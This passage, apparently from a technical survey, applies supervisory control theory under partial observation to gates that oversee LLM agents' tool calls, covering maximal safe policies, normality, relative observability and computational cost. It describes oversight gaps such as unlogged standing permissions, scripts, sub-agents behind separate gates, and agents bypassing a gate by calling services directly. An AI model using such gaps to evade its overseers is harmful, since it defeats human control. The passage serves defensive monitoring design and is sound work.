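There is always a smallest enforceable behaviour containing R, even though there may be no largest one inside K, because the intersection of prefix-closed observable behaviours is also observable. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are two such behaviours, and let s and t be look-alike histories in both, with sσ in both and tσ in L. Then tσ is in M₁ and M₂ because each is observable, so it is in their intersection. The argument requires prefix-closed behaviours because otherwise tσ might begin a sequence in M₁ and a different sequence in M₂ without beginning any sequence they share.

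Even this property fails when supervisors can force events. Tong and Cai consider a system in which f₁ or f₂ may follow an event e. One supervisor forces f₁ after e, and another forces f₂. The intersection of the two behaviours contains nothing after e, but a supervisor that can only force events cannot stop the system there, even if it sees every event.

Describing the smallest observable behaviour can also take a very large automaton. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Infimal Observable Superlanguages*, considers systems that can produce their events in any order. If an automaton with n states describes the required behaviour, an automaton for the smallest observable behaviour containing it needs at most 2ⁿ + 1 states, and in the worst case at least ¾ · 2ⁿ − 1.

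Intersecting policies corresponds to running overseers side by side, so that an event can occur only if all of them enable it. If each overseer is safe for its own rule, the combination is safe for all the rules, regardless of what each one logs. But the combination may be far from maximal, even for pure safety rules, where splitting the work loses no permissiveness under full observation. Suppose only connections are logged, and one team installs policy A and another policy B, both to protect the secrets. A keeps the network closed, and B keeps the file closed until the agent has connected. Each policy is maximal on its own, but together they allow only ε, so the agent can do nothing.

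## When does one most permissive policy still exist?

If the overseer sees every event it can block, a most permissive policy exists whenever any safe policy does, no matter how many other events it misses. Lin and Wonham proved this in 1988. The condition is Σc ⊆ Σo, where Σc is the set of controllable events (those the overseer can block) and Σo is the set of observable events (those it can see).

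The overseer in the secrets example faced a choice because it could open the file without seeing whether the agent read it. An overseer that sees every event it can block doesn't lose knowledge by enabling one. The log shows the event if it happens, and otherwise the overseer knows as much as if it had blocked it. The overseer may still miss uncontrollable events, but it couldn't have prevented those under any policy. A given log is therefore compatible with the same possible histories under every policy that allows it.

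### Normality

The proof uses a stricter condition than observability. Let M be a nonempty, prefix-closed part of L. M is *normal* if, whenever s is in M and t is a sequence in L that looks like s, t is also in M. Equivalently,

M = P⁻¹(P(M)) ∩ L,

where P⁻¹ collects all sequences that leave one of the given logs. As Schmidt, in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, puts it, M can be recovered from its observation and the system. An overseer with a list of the logs that M produces can tell from the current log alone whether the system is still inside M.

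Any union of normal behaviours is also normal. Suppose s is in the union, and t is a sequence in L that looks like s. At least one of the behaviours contains s. That behaviour is normal, so it also contains t, and so does the union. Unlike observability, normality depends on comparing s with every look-alike that the system can produce, and merging behaviours doesn't change that set.

Unions also preserve controllability, so K always has a largest part that is both controllable and normal, though this part may be empty.

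### Why the condition is enough

Every normal behaviour is observable. If s and t in M look alike and sσ is in M, then tσ looks like sσ, so tσ is in M whenever the system can produce it.

The converse holds for controllable behaviours if the overseer sees everything it can block. Suppose M is controllable and observable but not normal. Then some t in L is not in M but looks to the overseer like a sequence s in M. Let σ be the first event in t that leads out of M, so that t begins with t′σ, where t′ is in M and t′σ is not. Because M is controllable, the overseer can block σ and therefore sees it. Since s looks like t and σ is visible, s begins with some s′σ, where s′ looks like t′. Both s′ and s′σ are in M, so observability requires t′σ to be in M too, which is a contradiction.

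Schmidt states the equivalence without mentioning controllability, but the equivalence can fail without it. Suppose a system can produce one hidden, uncontrollable event u and nothing else. Then {ε} is observable, but it is not normal because u leaves the same empty log as ε.

The behaviour under any safe policy is controllable and observable, so under the condition it is also normal. It therefore lies inside the largest controllable and normal part of K. Some policy produces that part, and that policy is the most permissive safe one. An operator can again check workflows one at a time. Yin and Lafortune note that it is enough to compute this one behaviour and test whether it contains everything required.

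An overseer that can't see every event may have to block harmless behavior. Suppose an agent can read a shared folder (r) and open a connection (n), and a colleague can copy secrets into the folder (h). Each event can happen at most once, in any order, which gives 16 possible sequences. The only forbidden one is hrn, in which the secrets arrive, the agent reads them, and then it connects. An overseer that sees all three events can allow the other 15. An overseer that doesn't see h can't tell rn from hrn, so it has to block the connection after any read. This also rules out three harmless sequences (rn, rnh and rhn) and leaves 12. Without seeing h, no overseer can safely allow more, and this is the only safe policy that allows this much.

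The loss can be much larger. In *The Controllability Prefix for Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Moor and Schmidt describe a machine that must deliver workpieces of the requested quality. One of its tools may wear out unseen and then produce only low-quality workpieces. To guarantee the specification, the supervisor must never use this tool, even when it is new. Moor and Schmidt would prefer to use it until it wears out. Because the policy they computed is already the most permissive one, they know that no other supervisor can allow this under the same specification and that they have to relax it.

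### What changes if the agent must be able to finish?

A single most permissive policy still exists if the agent must always be able to finish. Moor and Schmidt list three conditions that a set of finished runs must meet for a nonblocking supervisor to produce it: the set must be controllable, the set of all initial parts of its runs must be normal, and the original set must contain every finished task that its own runs pass through. Unions preserve all three conditions, so there is a largest set that meets them.

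*Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) points out that the third condition is unnecessary if the supervisor, rather than the system, decides which runs count as finished.

Finding the policy does become harder, because a log may not show that the agent is stuck. Goorden and Reniers give an example in which a hidden event u may or may not occur before a visible event a. The event a leads to a dead end if u has occurred and to an accepted ending otherwise. An algorithm that works only on logs merges the two outcomes, finds an accepted ending among them and allows a, which the supervisor should block.

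Goorden and Reniers recompute which states can still finish after each round of deletions, because marking the dead ends in advance isn't enough either. In another of their examples, the system can finish after a only through b if u has not occurred. If u has occurred, b leads to a dead end and the system can finish only through c. The supervisor can't tell whether u has occurred, so it has to block b. The system would then be stuck after a if u had not occurred, so the supervisor must also block a.

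A unique best policy may be nearly useless. *Normal Sublanguages* (2026), a page in the manual of the software library libFAUDES, describes two machines in a row with room for one workpiece between them. The supervisor sees both machines start and can block either start, but it doesn't see the first machine finish. After it lets the first machine start once, it can't tell whether the space between the machines is full. A second start would show that the first machine had finished, but the supervisor can't allow one because the space may be full. It can't let the second machine start either, because the space may be empty. Production therefore stops after one workpiece. If runs must also end with the space empty, the supervisor can't even allow the first start.

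### The price of normality when the condition fails

Normality can also be used to choose a policy when the overseer can block events it doesn't see. The largest controllable and normal part of K still exists, and an overseer can enforce it. But this part may be far smaller than necessary, because a normal policy never blocks an unseen event. If M is normal and contains s, and an unseen event c can follow s, then sc leaves the same log as s, so M must also contain sc.

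If there are no uncontrollable events, as in the original secrets example, a formula that *Normal Sublanguages* attributes to Lin and Brandt gives the largest normal, prefix-closed part of K:

K − P⁻¹(P(L − K))Σ*.

The formula removes from K every sequence that leaves the same log as a forbidden one, together with all its continuations. In the secrets example, the only forbidden sequence is rn. If the overseer logs only reads, then rn, r and nr all leave the log r. Removing these from K leaves {ε, n}.

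Under normality, this overseer must keep the network open, because it doesn't see connections, and keep the file closed. But it could safely allow all of K by closing the network after the first read. If it logs only connections, normality requires it to leave the file open, so it must keep the network closed, which gives {ε, r}. If it logs neither, normality prevents it from blocking either event. The leak can then happen, so no normal policy is safe and the largest normal part is empty, although blocking both events would be safe. Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues warn more generally that methods based on normality may return nothing even though a solution exists.

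### Relative observability

Kai Cai, Renyuan Zhang and Murray Wonham proposed a less strict condition in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*. They fix a prefix-closed reference set C that contains K and lies inside L. A prefix-closed part M of K is *relatively observable* if, for all look-alike histories s and t and every event σ,

if sσ is in M, t is in C and tσ is in L, then tσ is in M.

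Ordinary observability has the same form, except that t must be in M. Relative observability also compares s with look-alikes in C that M excludes. Since C is fixed, unions preserve the condition, because any member of the union that contains sσ must also contain tσ. For systems with marked finished tasks, the definition also requires look-alike finished runs in C to be either all in M or all outside it.

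Every normal behaviour is relatively observable, and every relatively observable behaviour is observable. A smaller C makes the condition weaker, because there are fewer look-alikes to check. The smallest possible choice is C = K, which gives these results for the secrets example:

| The overseer logs | Behaviour under maximal policies | Largest relatively observable part of K | Largest normal part of K |
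|---|---|---|---|
| reads and connections | {ε, r, n, nr} | {ε, r, n, nr} | {ε, r, n, nr} |
| only reads | {ε, r, n, nr} | {ε, r, n, nr} | {ε, n} |
| only connections | {ε, r} or {ε, n, nr} | {ε, r} | {ε, r} |
| neither | {ε, r} or {ε, n} | {ε} | empty |

With only reads logged, relative observability yields all of K. With neither logged, it yields a more permissive policy than normality does, but a less permissive one than either maximal policy. It excludes n because a connection is forbidden after r, which looks the same as ε. It excludes r because allowing a read after ε would require allowing nr too, and nr begins with the excluded n. With only connections logged, it yields {ε, r}, one of the two maximal policies. An operator who prefers the other, {ε, n, nr}, can first remove r from K, which makes K observable, but relative observability doesn't spare the operator from choosing between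 the two by hand.

In a larger example from the same paper, two vehicles share a one-way track of four sections and must never be in the same section. The supervisor can stop a vehicle from moving into section 2, but doesn't see that move. When the first vehicle is in section 3 and the second is waiting at the station, a supervisor under relative observability can let the second vehicle enter section 1 and hold it there. Under normality, the supervisor may not block the unseen move into section 2, and from there the second vehicle could continue into section 3, so it has to stay at the station until the first reaches the end of the track.

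Cai, Zhang and Wonham also tested five automated vehicles in a factory, with ten blockable events. Under full observation, the supervisor has 4,406 states. In one case where they hid a single event, the normal supervisor was empty, meaning the method found no policy, while the relatively observable supervisor had 4,348 states. When they hid eight of the ten events, the normal supervisor was again empty, and the relatively observable one had 579 states. State counts are only a rough measure of permissiveness, since a stricter policy can need more states than a looser one.

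In these tests, which events were hidden mattered more than how many. Hiding three events left 163 states, fewer than hiding eight did. The three included the first vehicle's entry into zone 1, which the supervisor could still see when the eight were hidden.

In *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016) later gave an operator that computes the largest controllable and relatively observable behaviour for finite automata, much as the earlier operator computes K↑.

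### Gates on tool calls

Gu and Zhu's supervisor always has full information about the state of its net, so they don't need the theorem on partial observation. The theorem's implications for gates with less information, and for standing permissions, are inferences rather than published results about agents.

A gate can refuse a call only if it receives the call first, so it observes every event it can block, and the condition holds. It may not observe tool results, file changes or production incidents, but it couldn't have blocked those. In the design described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, for example, the result of a call is unavailable until the tool returns. A gate that must allow or refuse the call before then may need to be stricter, but it still has one most permissive policy.

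That policy may be very strict. In the two-phase version of the release agent, suppose the gate can't observe when an incident freezes releases. An incident may have happened just before any call to publish, and publishing during a freeze is forbidden, so the gate has to refuse every such call and the agent never deploys. Better rules inside the gate won't help, because this is already the most permissive safe policy. To allow deployment, the operator has to give the gate more information or accept some risk. Gu and Zhu suggest that the gate could query the source of a freeze before admitting a release. The gate observes the answer, so deployment becomes possible again if no incident can happen between the answer and the release.

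### Standing permissions

Administrators often grant network access, credentials and write access to a folder in advance, without logging each use. The overseer can then block these uses but doesn't see them, so there may be several incomparable maximal policies.

Goorden and Reniers consider the assumption that all blockable events are visible to be no real restriction in practice. Cai, Zhang and Wonham expect exceptions, because sensors can be too few, too expensive or broken. Exceptions are probably common for software agents, since opening a network port and logging its traffic are separate settings.

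One remedy is to turn each use into a call. Gu and Zhu recommend keeping the tools' credentials with a trusted broker, so that the agent can't bypass the gate by calling a service directly. If every use goes through the broker and the broker reports each one to the gate, this also satisfies the condition for a unique most permissive policy.

Adding a log can also restore a single most permissive policy, but only if it records the right actions. In the secrets example, an overseer that logs reads has one such policy whether or not it also logs connections, while an overseer that logs only connections has two maximal policies. An overseer that logs only reads can block connections without seeing them, so seeing every action it can block is sufficient but not necessary.

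Adding a log can mean that there is no longer a single most permissive policy. Suppose the overseer sees neither reads nor connections, and a connection is forbidden after a read and also before a maintenance window opens. If the overseer doesn't see the window open, it can never allow connections, so the best policy is to allow all reads. If it does see the window open, it can either allow reads throughout and block all connections, or block all reads and allow connections once the window opens. Neither policy is more permissive than the other, so someone has to choose between them. The overseer is still no worse off, because it can ignore the new log. The most permissive policy is guaranteed to be unique once the logs cover every event that the overseer can block.

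### Scripts and sub-agents

An agent can put many steps into one script and run it with a single call. Suppose the script might read the secrets and open a connection in an order the gate can't predict. If the gate can only admit or refuse the whole script, the call is the only event it can block. The gate sees that call, so the condition holds, and the unique best policy is to refuse the script.

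If the overseer can also run the script in a sandbox with either the file or the network closed, it can safely admit the script. But if the sandbox doesn't log individual reads and connections, the condition fails, and the overseer has to choose which to close. Either choice allows more than refusing the script did, so it would be a mistake to give up the sandbox controls just to have a unique best policy.

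With a log of reads from inside the sandbox, the overseer can leave both open until the first read, then close the network. The log has to arrive while the script is running, early enough for the overseer to close the network before the next step.

The same holds for a sub-agent if only the call that starts it goes through the gate, because the sub-agent's own actions are then like the steps of a script. If its calls go through the same gate as its parent's, the condition holds for both agents. Gu and Zhu allow for this by labelling each step in their net with the agent responsible for it and having the gate process calls one at a time.

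Two separate gates may have no single most permissive policy, even if each sees every call it can block. For example, one gate might control a parent agent that can read the secrets, while the other controls a sub-agent that can open a connection. The parent can tell the sub-agent what it has read, and neither gate sees the other's calls. If both gates allow everything, the secrets may leak. Allowing only the parent's call gives the behaviour {ε, r}, and allowing only the sub-agent's call gives {ε, n}. These are the same two maximal behaviours as for a single overseer that logs nothing. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes one overseer with one log. The gates can allow all of K if the first reports each read to the second before the sub-agent's next call.

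## How is a maximal policy found, and what does it cost to compute?

An operator who cannot add the missing logs still needs a policy for an overseer that can block events it doesn't see. The deletion algorithm for full observation won't produce one, because it chooses the enabled events separately for each system state. With an incomplete log, the overseer can only narrow the system's state down to a set of possible states, called its *information state*, and every decision has to be safe for all the states in that set.

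*A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin and Lafortune, 2014) describes a finite structure, called the all-inclusive controller, that contains every safe policy and no unsafe one. Once engineers have built it, they can find a safe policy just by choosing one decision wherever the structure offers several.

### Tracking what may have happened

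A decision is the set of events that the overseer enables until the log next changes. Let S be a set of states, γ a decision and σ an observable event. Two operations update the information state:

- UR_γ(S), the unobservable reach, contains the states in S and all states that the system can get to from them through unobservable events in γ.
- Next_σ(S) contains the states that σ leads to from those states in S where σ is possible.

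After the overseer issues γ, the system may be in any state in UR_γ(S). If σ then appears in the log, the new information state is Next_σ(UR_γ(S)), and the overseer decides again. The construction starts from the initial state and includes every admissible decision and, after each one, every observable event that may occur. Yin and Lafortune compare the result to a game in which the overseer and the system take turns.

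The structure must branch on decisions as well as on events, because the same log can mean different things under different policies. For the coding agent, an empty log rules out a read of the secrets file only if the overseer has kept that file closed.

The coding agent has five states. In state 0 it has done nothing, in state 1 it has read the secrets, in state 2 it has connected, in state 3 it has connected and then read, and state 4 is the leak. If the overseer logs only connections, the construction gives the following:

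| Information state | The overseer enables | Possible states until the log changes | Information state after a connection | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | nothing | {0} | – | yes |
| {0} | reads | {0, 1} | – | yes |
| {0} | connections | {0} | {2} | yes |
| {0} | both | {0, 1} | {2, 4} | no |
| {2} | nothing | {2} | – | yes |
| {2} | reads | {2, 3} | – | yes |

The table omits a second connection in {2}, which the agent cannot make. Enabling both events at the start is unsafe because the next connection may be the leak. After the engineer prunes that decision, three decisions remain in {0} and two in {2}. They combine into four policies, with the behaviours {ε}, {ε, r}, {ε, n} and {ε, n, nr}. These are the four behaviours that passed the observability test earlier.

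### Pruning without looking ahead

In a larger system, a decision that looks harmless might lead to an information state in which every further decision is unsafe. An engineer could work backwards to remove such decisions, as in the full-observation algorithm. They would delete any information state that had no decisions left, and any decision after which some observable event led to a deleted information state.

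Yin and Lafortune prove that a much simpler check is enough. Before building the structure, the engineer marks every forbidden state and every state from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to a forbidden one. A decision is safe exactly when the events it enables cannot take the system to a marked state, up to and including the next observable event.

The check can stop there because the overseer always has a safe way to continue. If the system is in an unmarked state when the next decision is due, the overseer can prevent any harm by disabling all controllable events from then on, so the engineer doesn't need to search for a safe policy beyond that point.

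Suppose a background service opens the coding agent's connection, which the overseer logs but cannot block. State 1 is now marked, since the connection may follow any read. The overseer must therefore keep the file closed until the connection appears in the log, and can then open it. The only maximal behaviour is {ε, n, nr}, even though the overseer still doesn't see reads.

The check implies that a decision that is safe in one information state is also safe in any smaller one, where some possibilities have been ruled out. Disabling more controllable events also keeps a safe decision safe.

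### A finite structure can hold infinitely many maximal policies

A finite structure can contain infinitely many maximal policies because a policy may make a different decision each time it returns to the same information state. This happens in the example with model calls, where the overseer sees every call to the language model but logs neither reads nor connections.

While the network is open and the file is closed, the information state after each call is {0, 2}. The overseer can either leave the network open, so that the next call leads back to {0, 2}, or close the network and open the file. A policy that switches at the m-th call takes the first option m − 1 times and then the second, so it has to keep count of the calls.

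An overseer that always makes the same decision in the same information state needs no counter, but it can follow only three of the infinitely many maximal policies: switch at the first call, never switch, or open the file from the start and keep the network closed. Yin and Lafortune show that, for any system, at least one maximal policy needs no counter, but others may need one.

### Greedy choice

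In each information state, a greedy policy chooses a safe decision that no larger safe decision contains. The resulting policy is maximal. Suppose another safe policy allowed everything the greedy policy allows and more. Consider the shortest log after which the other policy allows something extra. Until then both policies have allowed the same histories, so they are in the same information state. The other policy's decision there allows every event the greedy decision allows and at least one more. So a larger safe decision was available, which contradicts the greedy choice.

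The argument works only if the overseer ignores enabled events that cannot occur. Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues give an example with three hidden events, β₁, β₂ and β₃. The event β₂ cannot occur at first, but it can follow β₃, and the sequence β₃β₂β₃ is forbidden. An overseer that had already enabled β₂, because doing so seemed harmless, would have to block β₃, and would lose a possible event by enabling one that can't happen.

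If the overseer sees every event it can block, the greedy choice is unique. All hidden events are then uncontrollable, so every decision allows the same hidden events, and the overseer can check each controllable event separately. Enabling every event that passes gives the largest safe decision. Yin and Lafortune illustrate this with two vehicles approaching an intersection. The overseer can set one vehicle's speed to 2 or 3 and measures its position to within 0.5. The other vehicle drives at a constant speed of 3, which the overseer cannot change. Under the worst-case measurement error and disturbance, the single most permissive policy keeps the first vehicle at speed 2 until the second has crossed.

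For the coding agent with only connections logged, the first greedy choice can be to enable either reads or connections, which lead to policies A and B respectively.

The overseer can break such ties in favour of unobservable events by picking a greedy decision whose unobservable events are not a strict subset of another's. Yin and Lafortune prove that the resulting policy allows at least the largest controllable and normal behaviour. In the example, the overseer opens the file under this rule, which gives {ε, r}, the same behaviour as normality. If the overseer logs neither event, normality gives nothing, but the rule still gives {ε, r} or {ε, n}. An operator can therefore use this rule instead of normality without losing permissiveness.

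### A priority order over events

Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues let the operator rank the controllable events. After each log entry, their algorithm computes a decision as follows:

1. Enable all uncontrollable events.
2. Go down the list of controllable events. Skip any event that could not occur under the events enabled so far.
3. For the first event that could occur, check whether enabling it would make a marked state reachable before the next decision. Enable the event if not, and block it otherwise. Either way, remove it from the list and return to the top.
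4. When every event left on the list is impossible, enable them all, since this changes nothing.

For the coding agent, if the algorithm considers reads first, it enables them at the start. It then blocks connections, because a connection could now leak the file. The log stays empty and connections stay blocked, which is policy A. If the algorithm considers connections first, it enables them and blocks reads. Once a connection appears in the log, the information state is {2}. A second connection is then impossible, so reads are safe and the algorithm enables them, which gives policy B.

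The operator can change the order from one decision to the next. In the example with model calls, an operator who ranks connections first until the m-th call and ranks reads first afterwards gets the policy that switches at that call, so this method can produce all of those policies. In an example by Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues, swapping two hidden events in the order changes the decision from enabling β₁ to enabling β₂ and β₃.

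Their method improves on a stricter one by Heymann and Lin, which takes every state the system could reach if the overseer enabled all unobservable events, and blocks every event that the full-observation policy would block in at least one of them. Some of those states are unreachable once the overseer has blocked an event, so the stricter method may block other events needlessly.

A priority order is easy to state, but it ranks events by their immediate value without considering what they make possible later. An operator who cares slightly more about reads than connections might put reads first and get policy A, even though policy B allows both a connection and a later read. The operator could instead minimise the expected number of refusals, but this requires estimating what the agent is likely to attempt.

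### Keeping a required behaviour

The operator often knows which workflows the agent must be able to complete. If some safe policy allows this required behaviour R, the remaining question is whether the overseer could allow more without losing any of R.

Yin and Lafortune's paper on maximal permissiveness gave the first test of whether a policy is maximal. The test compares the policy with the all-inclusive controller. In each information state that the policy reaches, it checks whether a larger safe decision could replace the current one. The replacement must also leave the overseer able to safely enable everything the original policy would have enabled after any later log. The policy is maximal exactly when none of these states has such a replacement.

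Suppose the coding agent's overseer allows only a connection, so the behaviour is {ε, n}. In {0}, the only larger decision enables both events, which is unsafe. In {2}, the overseer blocks reads although they are harmless. Enabling them is a replacement, so the policy isn't maximal. Making this change gives policy B, which has no replacements.

A larger safe decision can't always replace the old one. In the earlier example with the events o, c₁ and c₂, enabling c₁ at the start is safe but forces the overseer to block c₂ after o. If the old policy enabled c₂ there, the agent would lose a sequence that the policy had allowed.

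If the test finds a replacement, a second algorithm by Yin and Lafortune builds a strictly more permissive policy, which may need more memory than the old one. In their example, the old policy blocks c₁ at the start and then sees either a or b. These events lead to different information states, so the old policy can safely enable c₁ after a and c₂ after b. The improved policy also enables c₁ at the start, and a and b then lead to the same information state, where enabling either c₁ or c₂ is safe but enabling both is not. To keep everything the old policy allowed, the overseer has to remember whether it saw a or b, so the algorithm splits states of the model to record this.

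The improved policy may still not be maximal. The operator can run the algorithm again, but each round may enlarge the model, and Yin and Lafortune could not show that the rounds always end. They solved this problem later in 2016, in their paper on range control, with an algorithm that constructs a maximal safe policy containing R.

### What if the agent must be able to finish?

Pruning is simple when safety is the only requirement, because the overseer can always block everything. Blocking everything doesn't work if the agent must also always be able to finish. Suppose the coding agent finishes only by connecting to the network and then reading the secrets. The greedy policy A opens the file at the start, which is safe, but the network then stays closed and the agent can never finish. Policy B lets it finish. The engineer can't see this difference from the first decision alone and has to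 examine what the overseer will do later.

Yoo and Lafortune published an algorithm in 2006 that finds a safe and nonblocking policy under partial observation, but the policy may not be maximal. Yin and Lafortune's *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) shows how to construct one that is also maximal. *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Nonblocking Supervisors for the Lower Bound Containment Problem* extends this to policies that must also allow a required minimum behaviour.

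*On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends games on information states to requirements about what an observer can predict, for example that a user must have advance warning of a fault. Whether a fault is predictable depends on what the overseer will enable later, which the algorithm has not yet chosen. The algorithm therefore assumes a set of future states and requires later decisions to be consistent with it. This turns the problem back into a safety game, and the resulting policy is maximally permissive.

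### Why the full table can be enormous

A system with N states has 2^N − 1 nonempty sets of states, and in the worst case the overseer may need a decision for each of them. The two-phase release agent has 32 states, so if its gate had an incomplete log, there could be up to 2³² − 1 information states, or about 4.3 billion.

The all-inclusive controller is larger still, because it also records the possible decisions. For N states and C controllable events, Yin and Lafortune give a worst case of 2^N + 2^(N+C) positions, which is about 4.4 trillion with 32 states and ten controllable events. Many systems reach only a small fraction of these positions. The coding agent has 31 nonempty sets of states, but under safe policies its overseer makes decisions in only two of them.

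The priority method avoids the full table by computing each decision while the agent runs. The overseer stores only its current information state, which is a list of at most N states. Computing the next decision takes time

O(max(NC², NE)).

The first term arises because the algorithm goes through its list of controllable events at most C² times in total and examines at most N states each time. The second covers marking dangerous states. With 32 states, 20 events and ten controllable events, the formula gives 3,200 basic steps, up to a constant factor, and the policy is still maximal.

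This bound applies only to safety, and it is linear in N, which may be huge if the model combines many components. If the components share no events and the rule splits into parts, Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues can divide the computation among several programs that exchange messages, without changing the resulting behaviour. For infinite models, they limit how far ahead the algorithm searches.

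If an operator computes the overseer's decisions only as they come up, the overseer will still never allow harm, but the operator may not find out that it blocks an important workflow until the agent attempts it. Checking for such blocks beforehand can require the exponential computation.

### Which questions are easy?

Many of the basic complexity results come from John Tsitsiklis. In *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (1987), he notes that dynamic programming easily solves the control problem when the supervisor sees everything (full observation). Even then, finding a supervisor with as few states as possible is intractable. An operator who wants the smallest supervisor, perhaps to make it easier to audit, therefore faces a much harder problem than one who accepts any correct supervisor.

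Tsitsiklis proved that the control problem under partial observation is intractable in general. According to Rudie and Willems (1993), he also found a special type of problem for which deciding whether a solution exists takes only polynomial time.

Deciding whether an overseer can produce one given behaviour exactly is the easy case, because any violation of observability involves just two histories that look the same to the overseer. A program can follow two histories side by side and record only the pair of states they have reached. With N states, there are at most N² such pairs, so the search is short.

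The problem becomes hard when the operator specifies only a required behaviour R and an allowed behaviour K, and any behaviour between them is acceptable. A policy that allows R may also allow sequences that combine permissions from different workflows, and a long harmful sequence might use a permission from a different workflow at every step. Comparing two histories at a time then isn't enough, and the program may have to track whole sets of states.

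Rudie and Willems note that no polynomial-time algorithm can produce the supervisor in general, even if a solution exists. The fast method for computing decisions one at a time is consistent with this result because it never writes out the full policy.

General safety games with imperfect information are harder than the overseer's basic safety problem. Dietmar Berwanger and Laurent Doyen proved in 2008 that deciding whether a player can win such a game is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and has no polynomial-time algorithm. In those games, a player must choose some action and may have no harmless one. An overseer can always block everything, so finding out whether a safe policy exists only requires checking whether the initial state is marked.

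### A procedure for any temporal requirement

Besides safety and the ability to finish, an operator might require that the agent can always return to a state in which a human can inspect its work. The mu-calculus is a logic that can express this and a very wide range of other requirements about what must happen and what must remain possible.

*You Can Always Compute Maximally Permissive Controllers Under Partial Observation* (Pinchinat and Riedweg, 2005) gives a procedure that works for every requirement in this logic. The procedure represents a controller by labelling the states it keeps. It uses a formula that is true exactly when the labelled part meets the requirement and no other labelling that meets it keeps strictly more states. It turns this formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the controllers satisfying the formula, then checks whether the automaton accepts any.

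By "maximally permissive", Pinchinat and Riedweg mean maximal. They add that a variant of the procedure can decide whether the solution is unique.

No maximal policy exists for some requirements, such as the earlier one that an agent must eventually stop rereading its files and hand in its work. In those cases, the procedure would report that none exists.

The procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2^(2^p), where p is a polynomial in the product of the sizes of the system and the requirement. Pinchinat and Riedweg left open whether a faster procedure exists. Under full observation, the time needed is only polynomial in the size of the system.

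Their controllers also cannot block events they don't observe. This restriction holds for a gate on tool calls, but not for the coding agent's overseer that logs connections and controls access to the file without logging reads. When safety is the only requirement, a single most permissive policy already exists under this restriction, so the procedure is useful mainly for more complex requirements.

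### Several overseers with different views

Rudie and Willems extend Tsitsiklis's results to several overseers. There too, deciding whether a solution exists takes polynomial time for a special type of problem but is intractable in general.

With richer requirements, the problem can become impossible for any algorithm to solve. *A Decidable Class of Problems for Control under Partial Observation* (Pinchinat and Riedweg, 2005) cites a result by Arnold, Vincent and Walukiewicz that the decentralised control problem is undecidable. This means no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system, every mu-calculus requirement and every two sets of observable events, whether two overseers could meet the requirement together.

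This difficulty comes from requirements that may not be met when both overseers block everything they can, such as the requirement that the agent get something done. Safety alone doesn't cause it, because if any pair of policies is safe, then so is the pair in which both overseers block everything they can.

Pinchinat and Riedweg show that the problem is decidable if the overseers' views are nested, meaning that one sees everything the other sees. The computation time may grow by another exponential with each additional overseer. The parent agent's gate and the sub-agent's gate each see only their own agent's calls, so their views are not nested. They become nested if the parent's gate reports every call to the sub-agent's gate. Sharing logs in one direction can therefore make the design problem decidable, and it can also let the gates allow more.

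### The costs compared

In the table, N is the number of states, E the number of events and C the number of controllable events. The overseer may have an incomplete log in every row except the first.

| Task | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find the most permissive policy under full observation | polynomial; O(N²E) with the deletion algorithm |
| Decide whether one overseer can produce a given behaviour exactly | polynomial |
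| Compute the next decision of a maximal policy, for safety alone | O(max(NC², NE)) |
| Build the all-inclusive controller | up to 2^N + 2^(N+C) positions |
| Test whether a given policy is maximal | O(2^(2N+2C)) |
| Decide whether some policy allows R and stays inside K | intractable in general |
| Find a maximal policy for any mu-calculus requirement, if the overseer sees every event it can block | doubly exponential |
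| Decide whether two overseers can meet any mu-calculus requirement, if neither sees everything the other sees | no algorithm exists |

### Computing on a smaller model

These are worst cases, but an incomplete log can also make the computation hard for real equipment. Komenda and Masopust computed supervisors for the patient table of an MRI scanner. They treated only the events named in a specification as observable and looked for the largest controllable and normal behaviour. For the most demanding of four specifications, the model had 3,840 states and 41 events. The direct computation ran out of memory after 74 minutes on a laptop with 15 GB.

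Komenda and Masopust then replaced the detailed model with an abstraction that kept 21 events and had 64 states. Computing the abstraction took 11 seconds, and computing its supervisor took one more second. Combining this supervisor with the detailed model took 14 seconds and produced the full supervisor of 211,200 states, which the direct computation had failed to produce.

With all events treated as observable, the direct computation took only a few seconds and produced the same behaviour. So in this case the missing observations didn't reduce permissiveness, but they made the direct computation much slower. The abstraction helped because the supervisor could observe every event that remained in it, so the problem became one of full observation. The experiment tested normality, so the timings don't show how long it would take to find an arbitrary maximal policy.

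An abstraction can also give the wrong answer, because it may hide differences that matter to the overseer. Researchers therefore use a condition called observation consistency. If two histories in the abstract model look alike to its overseer, then some detailed version of the first must look like some detailed version of the second. To preserve the largest normal behaviour, Komenda and Masopust need a stronger condition, in which every detailed version of the first history must look like some detailed version of the second.

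In September 2026, Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation: Where Observation Consistency Becomes Decidable* that no algorithm can check either condition for all finite models, even with only five events, two of them observable and three kept in the abstraction. They also showed that checking is possible if every cycle in the detailed model contains an event that is both observable and kept in the abstraction. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

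A model of a coding agent would fall into this class if every loop in the model included a logged tool call that the abstraction keeps. Engineers can also avoid the check by using an abstraction that keeps every observable event, or one that keeps only observable events. Komenda and Masopust prove that both conditions hold for either kind, and engineers can confirm that an abstraction qualifies by comparing two lists of events.

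## Does blocking as little as possible hinder a retrying agent least?

The policies described so far treat a blocked event as one that doesn't happen, as when a stoplight holds back a vehicle. But when a gate blocks a tool call, a language-model agent receives an error message and may propose another call. Each new proposal requires running the language model again, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu use the word *intrusiveness* for how much an overseer hinders the agent in this way. They prove that the most permissive safe policy can be far more intrusive than a stricter one.

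### What a refusal costs

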